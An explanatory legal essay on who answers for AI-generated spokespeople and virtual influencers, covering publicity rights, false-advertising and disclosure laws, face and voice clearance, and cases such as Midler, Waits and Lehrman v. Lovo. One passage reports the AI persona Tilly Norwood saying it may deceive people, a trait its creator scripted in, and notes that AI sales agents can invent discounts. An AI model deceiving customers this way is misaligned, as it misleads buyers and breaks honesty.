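# Legal accountability for wholly synthetic personas that resemble no one

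## What a wholly synthetic persona is and which laws reach it

A wholly synthetic persona is a character made with AI or computer graphics that appears human but that nobody would recognize as a particular real person. Businesses use these personas as spokespeople in advertisements and as virtual influencers, which promote products to followers on their own social media accounts. Some also serve as AI sales agents, which talk or write to customers in real time. Most law about fake people exists to protect real people, for example by letting someone sue a company that copies their face. Nobody can claim an invented face as their own, so any legal objection has to come from others, mainly people who saw the advertisement and believed it.

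A wholly synthetic persona differs from a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of a real person's face, body or voice. The two can look alike on a screen, and companies use them side by side. Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* (2025), a law firm's survey, describes livestream sellers whose replicas go on selling while they sleep, and pop groups whose members are entirely synthetic. The main legal difference is that a replica copies a real person who can bring a claim, and sometimes a claim can be brought even after that person's death. In 2019 filmmakers cast a replica of James Dean, more than sixty years after the actor died, and in 2024 California gave the beneficiaries of dead celebrities a right to sue over unauthorized replicas of that sort. *SB 1050* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an advertising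 bill, explains that synthetic performers correspond to no particular human being and that the state's existing law did not address them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had reached the same view two months earlier in its own *SB 1050* (2026). California has since enacted the bill, which closed part of that gap.

### From Betty Crocker to Tilly Norwood

Companies invented spokespeople long before software could generate them. In 1921 the flour company Washburn-Crosby, a predecessor of General Mills, ran a puzzle advertisement in the *Saturday Evening Post* and received thousands of baking questions along with the puzzle solutions. According to General Mills' *The Many Portraits of Betty Crocker*, the company invented Betty Crocker to sign the replies, combining a first name that sounded warm with the surname of a retired director. Smithsonian magazine's *The Real Betty Crocker May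 Never Have Existed* (2021) says the advertising department was mostly male, while its customers were mostly female and seemed more likely to trust a woman. A female employee supplied the signature, and other staff later learned to reproduce it. MNopedia, an online encyclopedia of Minnesota, dates the first Betty Crocker radio programme to 1924 and the first official portrait to 1936. Many of the women who wrote in debated whether she was real.

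The 1996 portrait helps define a wholly synthetic persona. The painter worked from a composite of photographs of 75 real women, and the result depicts none of them. A persona can be based on real people's faces and still be wholly synthetic if no one would recognize a particular person in the finished image.

Computer graphics made it possible for such characters to look like photographed people and appear to have social lives. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) dates the first post by Lil Miquela, a computer-generated young woman, to April 23, 2016. Her creators, Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou, did not explain what the account was until April 2018, when a staged "hack" revealed that Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, had produced it. Dapper Labs, a company that makes video games and collectibles, bought Brud in 2021. A *New York Times* article quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee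 describes the team at Dapper Labs that writes the story lines and captions, makes the images and arranges the partnerships. In August 2025, the account posted a picture of the character smiling beside Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, at a San Francisco music festival. The *Times* article also cites a figure of about $73,920 per post. Miquela had 2.2 million Instagram followers in October 2026, according to *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA* (Duran San Juan, 2026).

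Lu of Magalu is bigger and older. The character belongs to the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza, which uses it as both an advertisement and a shop assistant. The Business of Fashion traces Lu to 2003, when online shopping was just becoming practical for store chains. Lu now has 9.7 million Instagram followers, but Duran San Juan found that the most popular of its recent posts had drawn only 609 likes, so the follower count is probably a poor measure of how many people are paying attention. The sales figures are more informative. The retailer had long used a WhatsApp channel in Lu's name to update some 20 million customers on their deliveries. *IA vai transformar a jornada de compra no varejo* (De Blasi, 2026) reported in July that the channel now recommends products and completes the whole purchase inside the chat, and that it has passed R$100 million in sales.

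A persona can mislead people without that scale. Mia Zelu's account had 167,000 followers in 2025 when it made headlines for "attending" Wimbledon. The account placed an invented spectator at a real tournament, which is a different deception from using a celebrity's face.

Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress", is the best known of the recent cases. Eline van der Velden, founder of the London studio Particle6, unveiled the character in 2025 after about 2,000 iterations, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Norwood has since appeared in several advertisements, and the studio announced a feature film in July 2026. Particle6 openly describes Norwood as "an AI character" on the character's website, which also has a chat feature and a call for rules on consent, likeness and disclosure. There is also a claim that Norwood resembles a real actress; if it is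 correct, the character is not a wholly synthetic persona.

### Who answers for a persona

A legal person is a human being, or an entity such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A synthetic persona is neither, so any rights and duties connected with it belong to a human or a company. It cannot pay a fine or be held to a promise in court. Schwartz asked in *Virtual Influencers*, an early piece of legal scholarship on the subject, whether a robot could have its own right of publicity. Under present law, if a competitor copied Miquela's face, the complaint would belong to the character's owner.

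A person can be behind a synthetic persona's deception, though this is easy to forget when the persona talks. Edwards (2026), in *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, interviewed Norwood at a technology conference and asked whether it was allowed to deceive the people it works with. Norwood replied, "Strictly speaking, probably not," and added a line about creative interpretation of the truth. Norwood is a prompt, 15 pages of written instructions that van der Velden can run on any of the major language models. Van der Velden, who was in the room, confirmed having written the fondness for small lies into it.

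Some false statements will not have been scripted by anyone. The same interview produced unscripted gibberish, and an AI sales agent can make up a discount. Even then, some person or company decided to put the system in front of the public. Whoever controls what a persona says and does is usually called its operator. Rijo notes that the operator may be an agency, a studio, a brand or an individual. A campaign can involve several of these, plus the company that built the AI model and the platform that carried the advertisement. Working out how they share the blame is harder than establishing that someone is responsible.

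### A skin-cream campaign

In a hypothetical case, a skin cream company makes 30 video advertisements and places each one 12 times, for a total of 360 placements. All feature the same AI-generated woman, who says the cream cleared her rash in six weeks. Viewers who call the number on the screen reach an AI sales agent that speaks with her voice, answers questions about the cream and takes orders. The advertisements run in New York, California and the European Union. The company believes the woman resembles no one.

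Suppose the seller is right about that. Four bodies of law still bear on the campaign.

The right of publicity is a person's right, in many US states, to control commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity. California's version makes anyone who knowingly uses "another's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness" to sell goods without consent liable for damages. The word "another's" means that the identity must belong to a real person. Newer statutes cover more uses but keep this requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, Tennessee extended its law to voices in 2024, and Arkansas now covers simulated voices that are "readily identifiable and attributable" to a particular individual. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, would also give its new right to individuals. None of this helps a viewer who bought the cream. The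 right of publicity matters to the seller if the face or voice turns out to be a real person's, because that person then has a claim and the case no longer concerns a persona that resembles no one.

Deceptive-practices law protects buyers. California's False Advertising Law forbids statements made to sell something when the speaker knows, or should know, that they are untrue or misleading. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive practices, and the EU's counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Much in US law depends on whether a misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's decision about the product. The woman's line about her rash is a testimonial, a statement in advertising presented as the experience or opinion of someone other than the seller, although the woman does not exist. The seller cannot use her nonexistence as a defense.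 When the FTC revised its endorsement guides in 2023, it said, as Rijo reports, that they cover "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements."

Mandatory label laws require less proof. They require a visible or audible notice that a person or content is AI-generated, and omitting it is a breach even if nobody shows that a viewer was fooled or that the cream failed. Since June 9, 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose a synthetic performer if they know the advertisement contains one. A synthetic performer is roughly a computer-made figure that seems human but is not recognizable as any real person. California's SB 1050 sets a similar rule. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It obliges businesses that use AI professionally to disclose deep fakes, and it entitles people to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The second rule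 is plainly relevant to the telephone agent. It is less clear that the first covers the videos, because the EU definition of a deep fake refers to resemblance to "existing persons", and the woman in the videos resembles nobody in particular.

The law of agents and contracts governs what happens once somebody calls. In law, an agent is ordinarily a person who acts for another, the principal, and the principal is generally bound by what the agent agrees to within the authority given. Software is not a legal person, so "AI sales agent" is a commercial label more than a legal one. A court could treat the system as an instrument and its statements as the seller's own, or it could apply the agency rules by analogy. Either approach tends to make the seller responsible, though the results may differ for a promise the seller never authorized. For example, if the voice on the phone offers a full refund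 to any caller whose rash persists, labeling the voice "AI" does not settle whether the seller owes the money to a caller who relied on the offer. False statements on the call raise a further issue, since California, for one, provides remedies to individuals who suffer damage through fraud or deceit.

### The person depicted and the audience

These bodies of law address two different wrongs: taking and using a depicted person's identity, and giving an audience a false belief that it may act on. Schwartz distinguished them, asking whether publicity, privacy and defamation law make any sense for someone who does not exist, and treating consumers' mistaking the character for a real person as a problem of false advertising.

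A replica often wrongs both the person it copies and its audience, which can make the two wrongs hard to tell apart. Two variations on the skin-cream campaign show the difference. If the seller had copied a well-known actress without asking, but labelled every video plainly as AI-made and said only true things about the cream, the actress would have a strong complaint and the viewers hardly any. If she had instead agreed to the copy for a fee, and the replica described a rash she never had, the viewers would have the complaint, because nobody can consent on their behalf. The original campaign copies no actress, so it wrongs only the audience.

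A person whose face appears in an advertisement usually finds out, has a good deal at stake, and can hire a lawyer. A buyer misled by a synthetic persona has lost only the price of a jar of cream, and may never learn that the woman in the advertisement does not exist, so much of the enforcement depends on public authorities. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an injured buyer can use the state's Unfair Competition Law to seek an injunction and their money back but not damages, while the Attorney General and certain local prosecutors can seek civil penalties.

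The audience can also hold two separate false beliefs, that the woman is human and that the cream cleared a rash in six weeks. A label saying she is synthetic corrects only the first. People disagree about whether that first belief alone harms someone who bought a cream that works. SB 1050's drafters thought the belief mattered enough to legislate, and an early version of the bill declared that consumers have "a substantial interest in knowing" when a seemingly human performance is synthetic.

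The bill's backers also wanted to protect performers' jobs. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, and its author argued that undisclosed synthetic performers threaten California's entertainment workforce as well as deceiving consumers. Job loss fits neither kind of wrong, because an actor who loses a skin-cream job to an invented woman has been neither depicted nor deceived. The union objected that the software behind Norwood had been trained on the work of countless performers without permission or payment, which is a grievance about how the character was made. A label on the finished advertisement would help those performers only if audiences preferred a human once told.

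## Checking that the face and name identify no real person

If the skin-cream company is wrong that its presenter resembles no one, it will probably find out only when a real woman complains, after the advertisements have run. Checking the face and name beforehand costs little by comparison, but the company has to know what to look for.

### What a claimant must prove

One of a claimant's two routes in California is the right-of-publicity statute, reprinted in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, which applies only to someone who "knowingly" uses another's identity without consent. The claimant recovers $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any further profits from the use. To establish those profits, she only has to prove the company's gross revenue from the use, and the company then has to prove its expenses.

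The word "knowingly" helps a company that invented a face in good faith. If nobody there had heard of the claimant, it is hard to see how the company knowingly used her likeness. That defense probably weakens once she sends in a photograph of herself and the company leaves the videos up.

The other route is the common law, which judges have developed case by case. According to Schwartz (2025), in *AI Influencers and a Right of Publicity*, a claimant must allege that the defendant used her identity, took her name or likeness for its own advantage, had no consent, and injured her as a result. She does not have to allege that the defendant acted knowingly, and "identity" covers more than a name or a picture.

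New York relies on its Civil Rights Law alone because it has no separate common-law right, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law*. Section 50, in the New York State Senate's *Right of privacy*, makes it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising without written consent. Section 51, in the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages*, lets that person sue to stop the use and recover damages. Under section 51, knowledge matters only for exemplary damages, which a jury may add as punishment. Judging by the statute's wording, an honest mistake is a weaker defense in New York than under California's section 3344.

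In September 2026 California also added digital replicas to what section 3344 protects (GovBuddy, *SB 1111*, 2026). This closed off a possible argument that a computer-made face is not a "likeness" because no camera recorded it. The replica must still be "readily identifiable" as a particular individual.

### Identity without a copied face

Courts have found that an advertisement can use someone's identity without showing their face. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a cigarette company built a television commercial around a photograph of racing cars. It changed the number on Lothar Motschenbacher's car and added a spoiler carrying the brand name. Nobody could make out the driver's features, but the car kept its distinctive pinstriping, and some viewers inferred that Motschenbacher was driving. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held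 that he could pursue a claim.

In *Carson v. Here's Johnny* (1983), the Sixth Circuit held that a Michigan company had taken Johnny Carson's identity without using his picture. The company sold "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, borrowing the phrase that introduced Carson on television every night. The court added that a "J. William Carson" toilet would have been lawful, even though that was his name, because it would not have exploited his identity as a celebrity.

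The case closest to a synthetic persona is *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewelry beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. As Schwartz recounts, the Ninth Circuit rejected White's claim under section 3344, because a robot with mechanical features was not her likeness, but let her common-law claim go ahead. Five years later, in *Wendt v. Host International*, the same court considered animatronic figures that were based on two actors from the series *Cheers* and displayed in airport bars. It held that a trial should decide whether the figures resembled the actors closely enough to count as likenesses.

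Judge Alex Kozinski dissented when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *White*. He argued that the game board brought White to mind, not the robot's looks, so the court had given her a right over what she did for a living. In his view, celebrities could now object to anything that reminded the public of them, which would stifle parody and ordinary creative borrowing. This objection is serious and applies with some force to invented characters, which nearly always borrow from familiar types. But Kozinski lost, so anyone launching a persona in California has to plan for the majority's rule.

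For the skin-cream company, this means checking the finished advertisement as well as the face. Viewers could connect a generic woman in a white coat with a well-known television dermatologist if the set, the hairstyle and a catchphrase all match.

A person does not have to be famous to be identifiable. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), an advertisement showed a mother and daughter from behind, bathing nude. The mother's husband recognized them in a magazine, and New York's highest court held that a jury could find them identifiable.

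Names work in much the same way. If the company calls its presenter Karen Miller, thousands of people must share that name, and the name alone identifies none of them. The risk rises sharply if one Karen Miller is known for skin-care advice, or if the invented biography uses a real Karen Miller's town and job. A nickname can also identify someone. Schwartz cites a Wisconsin case in which the football player Elroy Hirsch could recover for a shaving gel called "Crazylegs" because the name only had to identify him clearly. New York courts are stricter and generally require a person's full, true name, with an exception for stage names that have almost entirely replaced it.

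### Resemblance nobody admits to intending

In 2025 the online retailer Shein displayed a shirt on an AI-generated model who looked very much like Luigi Mangione, then awaiting trial over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. Shein took the image down and said an outside vendor had supplied it. *The Business of AI Avatars*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, uses the episode to warn that inadvertent resemblance can trigger right-of-publicity claims. The resemblance may not have been inadvertent, since Mangione's face was widely shown in the news and someone at the vendor could have asked for it. Either way, Shein seems to have published the picture without anyone pointing out the resemblance.

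The dispute over Tilly Norwood is harder to judge. In October 2025 the Scottish actress Briony Monroe said she believed her image had been used to create the character. The British performers' union Equity supported her, and the company behind Norwood denied the claim. Neither the resemblance between two young brunettes nor the company's denial is strong evidence of whether her image was copied. The company's successive versions of the character, its prompts and any reference photographs would be far better evidence, if it kept them.

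People might still recognize the claimant in the character even if such records showed no trace of her. Neither section 3344 nor New York's statute has a rule for whether a coincidental resemblance counts as using her likeness. The company would argue that a likeness has to come from a real person, and that this face did not. The claimant would answer that her friends and employers see her selling skin cream, however the picture was made. A company would be unwise to rely on winning that argument when it could generate a different face.

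### Faces that leak from training data

A synthetic face can match a real person's without deliberate copying or chance. Image generators are trained on photographs of real people and sometimes reproduce one without anyone asking them to.

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024), Shahreza and Marcel studied six collections of computer-generated faces that other researchers had made to train face-recognition software without relying on real people's photographs. They used a face matcher to compare the generated faces with the real photographs each generator had learned from, then inspected the closest pairs. All six collections contained faces leaked from the training photographs. The study shows that generators of several designs leak faces, but it does not give the odds that any one image contains a leaked face.

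Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), came closer to measuring how often a generator reproduces its training images. They took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, and gave the model each image's caption 500 times, producing 175 million pictures. They identified near-copies of 109 training images, or about one in 3,200 of those they had targeted. Of the near-copies, 58 percent were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject.

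The rate is low even though the test was designed to find copies. The team chose images that appeared many times in the model's training data and used their exact captions as prompts. A company asking for "a woman in her thirties with clear skin" does neither. Still, the result shows that a prompt containing a real person's name, or wording close to a famous photograph's caption, is much riskier than a generic description.

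A generated face can leak the identity of someone in the training photographs without being an exact copy. Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (2021), used five face matchers to test whether faces from StyleGAN2, an earlier face generator, matched people in its training photographs more closely than chance would explain. Some of the matchers detected this and others did not. A company that runs only one matcher could therefore miss a resemblance that another would detect.

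### A clearance procedure

All three studies compared outputs with known training photographs. An advertiser usually has no access to the training data, so it has to start with the finished face and search for real people who resemble it.

The company should first save every prompt, reference image and rejected version, along with the model's name and version, because nobody can reconstruct these records later. It should require the same of any agency or vendor. If someone brings a claim, the records are the best evidence of whether the company acted "knowingly". They can also defeat its defense, since a prompt asking for someone "like" a named actress is close to a confession. ArentFox Schiff also advises asking vendors what their models trained on and whether they will indemnify the customer (cover the cost of a claim).

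A reverse image search then looks for the same picture elsewhere on the web. It is good at catching a photograph that the model memorized, but poor at recognizing the same face in a new pose. It may also turn up another company's persona because popular models can give different customers nearly identical avatars, as ArentFox Schiff points out.

Face matching handles new poses better. The software turns a face into a string of numbers and looks for stored faces, called the gallery, whose numbers are close. Its false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that it wrongly reports as a match. So:

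expected false matches = gallery size × false-match rate

With 50 million faces in the gallery and a false-match rate of one in a million, a search for a face that belongs to nobody will still return about 50 look-alikes. To reduce the expected number to one, the company would need a false-match rate of one in 50 million, and a threshold that strict would also miss more genuine matches.

Now suppose the generator did reproduce someone in the gallery and the matcher finds her. Only one of the company's 51 hits is real, so a given hit has about a 2 percent chance of being her. This estimate is rough, because a gallery may hold several photographs of one person and because matchers produce more false matches between people of the same age, sex and ethnicity than between random pairs. Even so, with a chance this low, a hit should lead to a closer look rather than immediate rejection. An empty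 result is also weak evidence, since the person may not be in the gallery.

Searching a large gallery of faces also raises legal problems. The EU's AI Act forbids building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, and Illinois restricts collecting face measurements without consent. The company should find out where a search service got its images before uploading anything.

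The name search should cover the full name, likely spellings and any social media handle, first alone and then with the persona's supposed job, city and product. For a persona called Karen Miller who promotes skin care, the useful query is "Karen Miller skin care".

Human review comes last, and it is the check most like the legal test. Reviewers who had no part in making the persona should watch a whole video and say whether the woman reminds them of anyone, before anybody suggests a name. Some of them should know the skin-care business, where the most likely claimants work. They should see the matcher's best candidates only after that, ideally mixed with random faces, because people who expect a resemblance tend to find one. If two reviewers independently name the same person, the company should change the face, because generating another would be easier than arguing about whether they are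 right.

Even a careful review cannot rule out a resemblance to a private individual whom none of the reviewers has met. The company therefore needs someone to receive complaints and a way to pull the videos quickly. Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025) reports that California expressly added court orders to the remedies under section 3344. Unless the order sets a different deadline, the company has two business days to comply, which is little time to remove a face from 360 placements.

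### Why looking alike is not enough

Under section 3344, a claim depends on identification rather than similarity alone. A person is readily identifiable in a photograph when someone viewing it with the naked eye "can reasonably determine" that the person shown is the person complaining. If similarity were enough, all 50 look-alikes could sue over a face that came from none of them. Anyone who resembled a human model could sue too, so hardly any advertisement with a person in it would be safe from a claim.

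A face matcher's score measures similarity, but the legal question is about identification, which is a belief about who someone is. Similarity is a matter of degree, and one face can be similar to many others. The robot in *White* looked nothing like Vanna White up close, yet viewers knew whom Samsung meant. Two strangers can also look strikingly alike without confusing anyone who knows either of them. The score therefore cannot settle the legal question, although a high one is a good reason to ask people whether they recognize the face.

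The naked-eye rule is written for photographs, so a court might not apply it exactly as written to a generated face. The court would probably still reach much the same result, because the definition of a digital replica also depends on whether a person is readily identifiable.

### A face learned from many performers

SAG-AFTRA's complaint about unpaid training on performers' work can also be read as a claim that a face learned from many performers uses all of their likenesses and so wrongs each of them.

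California's legislature faced a similar question when it defined "synthetic performer" in SB 1050. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill at first covered figures "not based on, derived from, or intended to depict" any identifiable person. That wording made the definition depend on how a figure was made. An advertiser could have altered a woman's photograph until nobody would recognize her, then argued that the figure was "derived from" her and needed no label, and viewers could not have checked the claim.

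An April 2026 amendment replaced that test with one based on appearance, and the enacted version covers a performer "not recognizable as any identifiable natural person". A figure can now qualify whatever its model learned from, so a face derived from many people can qualify if it is recognizable as none of them. The amendment did not settle whether training on performers' work is fair, and SB 1050 never included payment for performers.

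Section 3344 similarly denies a claim to someone whom a photograph shows only as part of a crowd or a team, without singling her out. It would be odd to give a stronger right to an actor who does not appear in a synthetic image and whose footage affected it in some untraceable way. The performers can fairly reply that a spectator merely happened to be there, whereas the developer sought out their work because it was valuable. That is a good reason to think someone owes them money, but it does not make the finished face a likeness of each of them.

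The argument gets stronger as the number of contributors shrinks. Nobody can pick out one of the 75 women behind Betty Crocker's 1996 portrait, but a composite of two sisters might well be recognizable as both. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that models sometimes memorize and reproduce distinctive or often-repeated material, so a performer who appeared often enough in the training data could find her face in the output. She would then have an ordinary individual claim, without needing the theory that every contributor has one.

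For everyone else, bargaining looks more promising than the right of publicity. The same committee describes SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement with the studios, which bars synthetic performers unless they bring "significant additional value" to a production. Producers must first notify the union and negotiate, and the union can go to arbitration if the two sides fail to agree. Bargaining suits a grievance that performers share, but the agreement binds only the producers who signed it, so it would not cover a skin-cream company that creates its own synthetic performer.

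### Whether the persona should have a right of its own

Schwartz asks the reverse question of what should happen when somebody copies the persona. If a rival used Karen Miller's face to sell its own cream, could her owner sue for a violation of *Miller's* right of publicity?

In many states, the right of publicity plainly does not protect a synthetic persona that depicts no real person. Florida and Pennsylvania protect a "natural person", and New York protects a "living person". California is less clear. Section 3344 protects "another's" likeness without defining the word, and Schwartz argues that courts have called it a right of living persons only in passing, to distinguish it from the separate statute for the dead. The laws of Oklahoma, Massachusetts and Rhode Island are similarly unclear. Schwartz found no decision about a virtual influencer, and the closest cases weigh against protection.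 In 2015 a federal court in California held that an Italian flooring company had no common-law right of publicity when a racing game showed its branding. In 1945 a New York court rejected in one sentence the idea that the state's statute covered a dog in a biscuit advertisement.

Whether the law should protect personas depends on the purpose of the right, which courts have never agreed on. If the purpose is to reward work, Schwartz observes, an invented influencer has a stronger claim than most people, whose faces are not the product of their work. Preventing unjust enrichment also supports protection, since a copier profits from someone else's investment whether or not the face belongs to a real person. Privacy and autonomy are weaker justifications, because a persona has neither. Schwartz tries to defend them by pointing out that some people use avatars to explore their own identities,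 and that copiers often cannot tell which influencers are human, so protecting all influencers would protect the human ones.

The argument from work is the most persuasive of these, but it shows only that the owner's investment deserves some protection. Trademark law can already cover a persona that customers associate with one seller, and copyright may cover a sufficiently distinctive character. Schwartz is right that both leave gaps, particularly because the US Copyright Office will not register the parts of a work that AI generated. But filling those gaps with a right of publicity would, as she acknowledges, raise awkward questions about who may sue and for how long. Many states measure the right's duration from the holder's death, and a synthetic persona like Lil Miquela, who stayed nineteen for years, does not die.

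If an invented face has about 50 look-alikes in a gallery of 50 million, some of those people may be models or sell skin cream themselves. A broad right in the Karen Miller persona could then let the company that owns it threaten to sue a real woman for advertising with her own face.

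## Checking that the voice imitates no real speaker

Karen Miller also needs a voice for the 30 videos and for the AI sales agent that answers the phone. The skin-cream company could clone one speaker, blend many, or describe the voice it wants to a generator. People recognize voices much as they recognize faces, so any of these methods could give a real person a legal claim. The leading American cases involve human impersonators, but their reasoning also applies to software.

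### Two singers who would not do commercials

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made a series of television commercials for Ford, each using a popular song of the 1970s. The agency wanted the original singers, but Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he heard the job was a commercial. Judge Noonan (1988) recounts in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* that the agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backup singer for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as she could. Several people told Midler that the result sounded exactly like her.

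The agency had licensed the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The Ninth Circuit agreed that section 3344, California's right-of-publicity statute, did not help her, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and "likeness" meant a visual image. But it allowed a common-law claim provided that the singer's voice was distinctive and widely known and the advertiser had deliberately imitated it to sell a product. The call to Midler's manager hurt the defense. Noonan asked why the agency had coached a sound-alike if Midler's voice had no value to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992) reports that Midler won $400,000 from the agency and that the Supreme Court let the judgment stand.

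In the second case, an agency saw the risk and went ahead anyway. Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice, had said publicly for years that musicians should not do commercials. *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (Boochever, 1992) describes how the agency Tracy-Locke modeled a Doritos radio commercial on one of his songs and hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. At the recording session, the executive producer asked Carter to tone it down, but nobody liked the result. The producer also recorded a safer version with another singer. A senior colleague phoned the agency's lawyer for ten minutes, but mentioned only that the commercial had the feeling of Waits's music. The colleague then recommended Carter's version to Frito-Lay and promised that the agency would cover the cost of any lawsuit.

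Frito-Lay argued that it had copied Waits's style, which anyone may do, and not his voice. The jury disagreed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its verdict. A voice is distinctive if its qualities identify it with a particular singer. It is widely known if many people across a fairly large area know it, so Waits did not have to be as famous as Midler. The trial judge had also told the jury that it could find for Waits only if listeners familiar with him believed he was singing, and that merely being reminded of him was not enough. The appeals court noted that this requirement went beyond *Midler* and declined to say whether it was correct. An advertiser therefore cannot assume that a voice is safe to use because it only reminds people of a star.

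Waits also won on false endorsement, a claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The jury had to decide whether ordinary consumers were likely to think he sang in the commercial and endorsed the chips. Several witnesses said they had believed the singer was Waits.

The jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for injury to his feelings and $75,000 for harm to his goodwill and future publicity value. It added $2 million in punitive damages, three-quarters of it against the agency, Tracy-Locke. The court struck out a further $100,000 for false endorsement because it compensated him twice for the same services, but let him keep his attorneys' fees. The punitive award rested on what the defendants knew, since Tracy-Locke's staff were familiar with *Midler*, which the court had decided three months earlier.

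### Cloned, blended and prompted voices

Cloning one speaker makes deliberate imitation easy to prove, since the purpose of the process is to reproduce that person's voice. But *Midler* also requires the voice to be widely known, and most voice actors' voices are not. An advertiser could therefore clone an obscure narrator without committing the wrong that *Midler* describes, and the narrator would need a statute or a contract to support a claim.

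A blended voice is safer if nobody tried to imitate anyone and no contributor is recognizable. But one contributor may still be recognizable, as in a composite face. If one speaker supplied most of the blend, or an engineer adjusted it until it resembled her, she could have much the same complaint as someone whose voice the company cloned.

People whose recordings went into such systems have also begun suing the developers. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that in August the two companies asked federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who say their voices helped develop AI. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes a proposed class action by musicians who accuse an AI music generator of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes. These suits resemble SAG-AFTRA's complaint about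 faces, and the same answer seems right.

Asking a generator for a voice "like" a star's is the closest equivalent to what Ford's advertising agency did in *Midler v. Ford*, when it told Ula Hedwig to sound like Bette Midler. The prompt would be as damaging as one that asked for an actress's face. If the output sounds like nobody in particular, there is probably no imitation to sue over, but the company has still created an embarrassing record for no benefit.

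*Midler* expressly protected only professional singers, and Karen Miller speaks rather than sings. The court's reasoning seems broad enough to cover speech, since Noonan observed that people know a friend from a few words on the phone. A current lawsuit by David Greene, a former NPR host, may settle the point. He is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a tool that can turn documents into podcast-style conversations. Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge has overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a complaint fails even if everything in it is true, but Greene still has to prove his facts.

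### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed ruling on cloned voices concerns two actors in New York, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. Lovo, a company that sold synthetic voice-overs by subscription, found them on the freelance marketplace Fiverr through accounts that did not name the company. It paid Sage $400 in 2019 for what it called internal test scripts, and Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings to be used for "research purposes only". The actors allege that Lovo turned the recordings into "Sally Coleman" and "Kyle Snow", two voices that any subscriber could use. They learned of this when they heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice.

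Judge Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, decided which claims could go forward, assuming that the actors' account was true.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | "Voice" includes a recognizable digital clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it allegedly could not give |
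| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording in promotions | Survived | Lovo had not bought promotional rights |
| Copyright: training the AI model | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not stop others from imitating its sounds |
| Copyright: contributing to customers' infringement | Dismissed | The actors alleged no facts showing that customers copied the original recordings |
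| Lanham Act: false association | Dismissed | The actors' voices were mainly the service they sold, not a sign of who supplied it |
| Lanham Act: false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly sold clones, and the Act's false-advertising rule does not cover false claims about licensing |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces these claims |

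The Civil Rights Law claim matters most for a synthetic persona because it does not require fame. Lovo argued that because New York had expressly protected dead people from digital replicas, living people must lack that protection. Oetken rejected this because the state's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can be a living person's "portrait". The invented names did not help Lovo either, since a company could then copy anyone's voice and escape liability by giving it a name such as "Kyle Snow".

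The ruling offers less guidance on blended voices. The actors alleged that Lovo had copied their entire voices, and Oetken contrasted this with borrowing an attribute such as tone or pitch. A speaker whose voice made up only a small part of a blend would find it much harder to rely on that reasoning.

The Lanham Act ruling protects people who naturally sound alike. Oetken imagined a newcomer to the business whose voice happened to resemble Lehrman's. Because the Act does not require intent, the actors' theory would have let them sue the newcomer just for working. A star in Waits's position is different because listeners may take the voice itself as an endorsement.

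Claims under section 51 normally expire one year after first publication, but a new publication starts a new one-year period. Oetken thought this could plausibly apply to software that keeps producing new clips. The skin-cream company's AI sales agent says something new on every call, so the company may never be able to assume that a claim over the agent's voice has expired. Oetken also wrote that Lovo's customers could be liable under sections 50 and 51, just as Lovo could. A company that buys a voice in good faith, with a promise of "full commercial rights", can still face a claim from the speaker.

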